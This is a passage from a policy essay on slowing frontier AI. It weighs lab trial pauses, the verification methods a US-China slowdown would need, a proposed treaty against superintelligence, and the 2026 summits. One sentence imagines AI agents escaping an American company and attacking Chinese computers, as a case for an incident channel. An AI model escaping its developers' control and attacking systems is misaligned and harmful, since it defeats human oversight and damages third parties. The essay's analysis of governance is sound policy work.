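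The game shows what a trial pause might be worth. At the higher risks, moving from a race to a joint slowdown raises each side's expected score from −2.5 to 6, a gain of 8.5. If a short trial lowers the first company's score by 1 point, it is worthwhile when the chance that the others follow is more than about 12%. If it lowers the score by 4 points, the chance must be nearly 50%. At the lower risks, no rival would follow, because racing alone would give it a higher score.

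The chance that every rival follows shrinks as the number of rivals grows. If three rivals each independently had a 50% chance of following, all three would do so one time in eight, just enough to justify the trial pause that sacrifices little. With four rivals, the chance would be about 6%. In practice, the second company to stop would probably make the third more willing, so these figures are somewhat pessimistic.

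Alexander and Irving therefore disagree partly about how rivals would respond to a pause and partly about how much a company would lose by trying one. Alexander's objection applies most strongly to a company that stops for good while its rivals see little danger. Irving's case is strongest if the pause is short, the staff stay and some rivals are frightened enough to want an excuse to stop.

A small lead weakens both positions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", which makes a long trial risky. But the fallback also needs a lead, and *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic would probably have less than a month to spend on alignment when the time came. If that is right, the careful company would give up the chance to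 start a pause now to protect a few weeks of safety work later.

Anthropic's six-week delay isn't a proper test of Irving's plan, because the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its next model, and didn't make the delay depend on what others did. Amodei announced it on 30 November, after it had begun. A trial meant to persuade rivals would need a public start, an invitation to join and a date for deciding whether to continue.

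Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, proposes something similar for the whole country in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so he sees little hope of doing it without China.

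A two-month national trial pause would use up between a quarter and a half of the present US lead if China continued at full speed. Chinese leaders would have little reason to follow if they see AI mainly as an economic opportunity, which would make the trial hard to justify. It is easier to justify if they fear losing control as much as Xi's public statements suggest, but they would still need a way to verify that American companies had stopped.

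## Whether a joint US-China slowdown could be agreed and checked

Neither government would hold back for long on the other's word alone, so a joint slowdown would require each to be able to check whether the other was still training more powerful models. Both would also have to prefer the terms to racing. Checking very large training runs looks feasible, but checking research ideas is much harder. The two governments have not begun to discuss terms for a slowdown.

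### What each country would have to check

An agreement would have to cover large training runs, chips that could power a secret run, and research that improves models without needing many chips.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of calculations. If N chips each do e useful calculations a second for t seconds, then

size of run = N × e × t

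An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. The table shows how many H100s could finish a run in three months, and how much power they would draw at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

| Size of run | H100s working for three months | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | 2 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | 18 megawatts |
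| 10²⁷ FLOP | 130,000 | 180 megawatts |

The largest training runs of 2026 draw over 100 megawatts. A site using that much power needs its own substation and is easy to spot in satellite images. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a few server racks in an ordinary office building. An agreement that capped training runs at today's largest size would therefore be far easier to check than one with a much lower limit.

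Hidden chips would make a slowdown harder to check in both countries. American cloud companies hold about 16 million H100-equivalents. If they declared 99% of them, the remaining 160,000 would be enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. American officials couldn't be sure of China's total, since estimates of the chips smuggled there differ by more than a million H100-equivalents.

Counting chips doesn't reveal better algorithms. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate cited by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That one idea was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress. A small team could find the next such idea with a modest number of chips, and a rival might learn of it only when a much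 better model appeared.

### Methods of verification

No single method covers all of this, but several together could make cheating risky.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How ready it is | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that disappear after sale | Smuggled chips, and any that a government leaves out | Makers have sales records, but the two countries share no registry | Customers and orders |
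| Location check | A chip that has moved abroad | What the chip is doing | Feasible on recent chips, if owners install the software | Rough locations |
| Satellites and power records | Large sites | Small sites, and what the large ones are used for | Intelligence agencies can do it now | Very few |
| Data-centre inspection | The number of chips and how they are connected | Undeclared sites | Needs consent and trained inspectors more than new technology | Site layout, perhaps customers and models |
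| Records from chips or their network | Forbidden training on known chips | Chips without the equipment | Small pilots | Few if the design works, many if it fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Experiments, plans and unreleased models | Whatever staff hide from them | Under way at Anthropic | Nearly everything |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Loyal or isolated teams | Depends on legal protection | Whatever the person knows |

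A registry would list each AI chip's serial number, owner and location until it was scrapped. New chips would be easier to register because so few factories make them, though China would have to open Huawei's and SMIC's records too. Chips already sold are harder to trace, as Nvidia found when it audited Megaspeed.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip in Malaysia had not moved to Shanghai. But Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to update the chips' software.

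Satellites can photograph new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines without anyone's consent. Electricity use can also help show whether a site is training a model or serving customers, because a training run keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock, while customer demand rises and falls. An operator could disguise the pattern by giving the chips dummy work.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are used for. In much of post-training, a model writes millions of answers and learns from the graded ones, so the chips spend most of their time doing the same work as when they serve customers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists claims that a company might prove to outsiders, including that certain chips only run models and never train them, and that the model in use is the one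 that passed agreed tests.

Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s. A device called a network tap copies the data passing in and out of the rack, and inspectors can then repeat some of the work on chips they trust. If the results don't match, the operator has run something other than what it declared. Inspectors would need to repeat very little. If a fraction f of the work is forbidden and they repeat k randomly chosen pieces, their chance of catching at least one forbidden piece is

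1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the work is forbidden, checking 300 pieces gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden piece. This assumes that the tap records everything and that the operator can't predict which pieces the inspectors will choose.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing similar methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including the failures. That should produce better evidence than a developer's assurances. But a frontier data centre has thousands of racks, and nobody has yet shown that these methods work at that scale against a government determined to cheat.

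Each country would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept monitoring devices that only Americans had designed. It would help to design the devices jointly and to let each side take apart a random sample of them.

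Only people inside a company, such as staff or embedded evaluators, are likely to notice an important new algorithm. But Beijing is unlikely to let an American organization such as METR work inside DeepSeek, and Washington is unlikely to let a Chinese one work inside OpenAI, so each country might have to rely on evaluators from a third country. Whistleblowers could report projects that evaluators never see. If 500 people worked on a secret project and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them reported it that year.

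A government can make whistleblowing less likely by choosing loyal people and punishing leaks. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, but Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This is a good reason not to rely on whistleblowers alone, though it isn't a fair test of all the verification methods together, because the treaty had no inspections.

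### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented one of the most complete proposed agreements at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The agreement would stop the development of superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing models.

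The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover new models trained with just over a quarter of that computation. The limit is this low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models more capable with the same amount of computation.

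Police and intelligence agencies would find existing AI chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some inspections.

A group of 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit makes sense for one isolated group. But the group would take only about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, above which a run needs approval, and nobody would be monitoring it. Eight such groups could finish a banned 10²⁴ FLOP run in three months if they could work together efficiently over the internet. That run would still be far below today's frontier, so the main danger is that better algorithms would gradually make small runs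 more powerful.

The coalition would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Work on specialized AI, such as the systems in self-driving cars, could continue. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors might allow only methods on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research. Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

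The coalition would begin with export controls on countries outside the agreement. Anyone who tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other measures to disrupt the project. These measures would work against a small country, but if the United States or China broke the agreement, the other could do little except start racing again or attempt sabotage.

A country could also break the agreement quickly, because the chips would still exist. If it took control of a million H100-equivalents and had the data and software ready, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, but they say that keeping the chips lets people go on using safe AI. Keeping them seems the right choice for an agreement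 meant to win political support, though it gives the other side very little warning of a violation.

Restricting research and tracking scientists could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. The reply is convincing if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, or impossible with anything like today's methods, people would live under these controls for a long time without benefit.

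They admit that the agreement would give up the American lead and could expose sensitive information. They also think neither government is worried enough to accept it, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. An intermediate agreement on pacing could set a limit near today's frontier without banning research. It would be easier to check, but would need frequent revision as algorithms improved.

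### What nuclear arms control does and doesn't teach

Amodo finds the Cold War encouraging because scientists developed ways to check nuclear agreements between countries that deeply distrusted each other. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites. But progress was slow. The test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, and American inspectors first visited Soviet missile bases under a treaty signed 24 years later, in 1987. AI companies may reach dangerous capabilities long before governments have had that much time to practice checking agreements.

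The comparison fails in other ways too. A hospital and a secret AI project may use the same chips, whereas a nuclear warhead has no civilian use. A stock of chips also becomes more powerful whenever somebody finds a better algorithm, unlike a missile in storage. And the Americans and Soviets had roughly equal arsenals when they agreed to limit their missiles, while the United States has far more AI compute than China.

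China has never accepted a treaty limit on its number of nuclear warheads, and argues that the United States and Russia should first reduce their much larger arsenals. Beijing could make the same objection to any limit on AI that preserved the American advantage. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms together for the first time on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026), which noted that the meeting might soon be forgotten.

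### What the two sides could offer each other

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. So they want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development, then offer to drop that threat in return for a deal that slows both countries.

If chip controls made China fall further behind each year, Beijing would be better off with a deal that kept its lag from growing, and better off still with one that let it catch up. But the threat of controls can push Beijing toward a deal only if Washington is able to carry it out and willing to withdraw it. American policy so far meets the first condition better than the second. The new rule on rented chips could slow China considerably, but the United States imposed it without asking for anything in return. It had also kept chip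 controls out of the AI talks in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Whether both countries would agree to a deal depends largely on what it limits. China would probably refuse a freeze on both countries' chip stocks, because its own would stay at about a tenth of the American total. If both accepted the same maximum size for a training run, China's best models could become as good as America's, while the United States would keep far more compute for running models. That might suit China, which cares a lot about spreading AI through its economy, but the United States would have to give up its lead in model quality, which is the lead it most wants to keep. A deal with a fixed end date would be easier for both to accept because neither country's position would be permanent.

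IFP would rather prepare for an agreement than negotiate one now. Its 23 recommendations include a government-industry consortium to develop verification technology, prizes for new methods, a fully verifiable data centre and better American monitoring of foreign compute. IFP also wants the two governments to use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Most of this would be useful even if the danger proved small. For example, verified data centres could help companies protect their models from theft.

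IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, to give the United States more time and leverage. This recommendation is compatible with Salib's plan if Washington says which controls it would relax and what it would want in return. Otherwise, Chinese officials have good reason to see the preparations for cooperation as a minor part of a policy of holding China back.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think-tank in Washington, asked for smaller steps before the September summit. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two countries find a way to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore what else they could agree on. An agreement would need a shared definition, because if officials can't agree on which AI behaviour is dangerous, they can't agree on when a slowdown should begin or end.

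Other analysts expect cooperation on particular dangers at most. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought one was possible on the most dangerous risks. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement of any kind. Events have so far supported Campbell, if an alert system counts as cooperation. Both countries lose if terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon, and both can help prevent that without giving up their positions in the AI race. But such cooperation doesn't give safety researchers more time, which is the purpose of a slowdown.

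### What the summits of 2026 produced

The two countries had one modest agreement to build on. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they spent more time on trade and reached no agreement on AI, according to *How A.I. Was the Elephant in the Room at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

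On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country warn the other of serious AI incidents. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Placing AI under trade negotiators gives the issue regular meetings and senior attention, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the talks.

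Trump ruled out moves toward US-China AI guardrails before he met Xi in Washington on 24 September. He said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit produced a formal AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither government announced any limit on training. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the dialogue, in almost the same words, as a way "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Washington expected the next exchange by November and Beijing in November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*.

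The channel could be useful if a group of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers. Without a prompt explanation, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. But the channel depends on each government admitting failures that its companies would prefer to hide. On 17 November the governments still hadn't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

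Bessent had set out a fuller agenda a week earlier. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If testers in both countries came to use similar methods, they could later agree on capability thresholds for a slowdown. The exchange may therefore be more useful than a declaration by the presidents.

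Accounts of the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November describe Trump and Xi discussing AI, but no separate session of the dialogue. It is unclear whether officials held one before the month ended. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He still opposed strong regulation, so the guardrails he has in mind probably don't include a pause.

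Bessent claimed a more definite result. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima agreement well beyond nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions only Xi's general appeal for human control, so the two governments may understand the agreement differently. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell an officer who weighs a recommendation from one who approves hundreds without reading them.

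Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide on tariff cuts and the trade truce. Without requiring either country to slow down, they could make the September agreement more useful by naming the officials who will run the channel, defining what counts as a serious incident and setting a date for technical talks.

### What the new Congress could change

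Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They can't negotiate with China in Trump's place, and a formal treaty would need support from many Republicans because two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. But Congress can decide much of what the United States would bring to a negotiation.

The easiest first step would be to fund verification. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Many training runs cost more than that. Congress could also require companies to report on automated AI research and protect employees who reveal dangerous projects. American officials would then know more about what US companies are doing, and the United States can't credibly promise to limit research that its government doesn't know about.

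Trump could veto such laws, and only a two-thirds vote in both houses would override him. Chip controls have that much support in the House. But if the Senate doesn't pass the House's bill on rented compute by early January, the bill will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again. Tighter controls would increase American leverage, but if Congress wrote them into law without letting the president relax them, he couldn't offer to relax them in a deal. Tighter controls would also strain the trade truce, and analysts quoted by CNA already see the shifting politics in Washington as a threat to it.

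Congress could instead pass a law limiting the largest training runs, with the limits taking effect only when the president certifies that China has accepted the same limits and that inspectors can check compliance. American companies would lose nothing if Beijing refused. Chinese officials would know that the offer had the force of law, though a later Congress could repeal it. Trump would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto, and he would still have to make the offer to Beijing.
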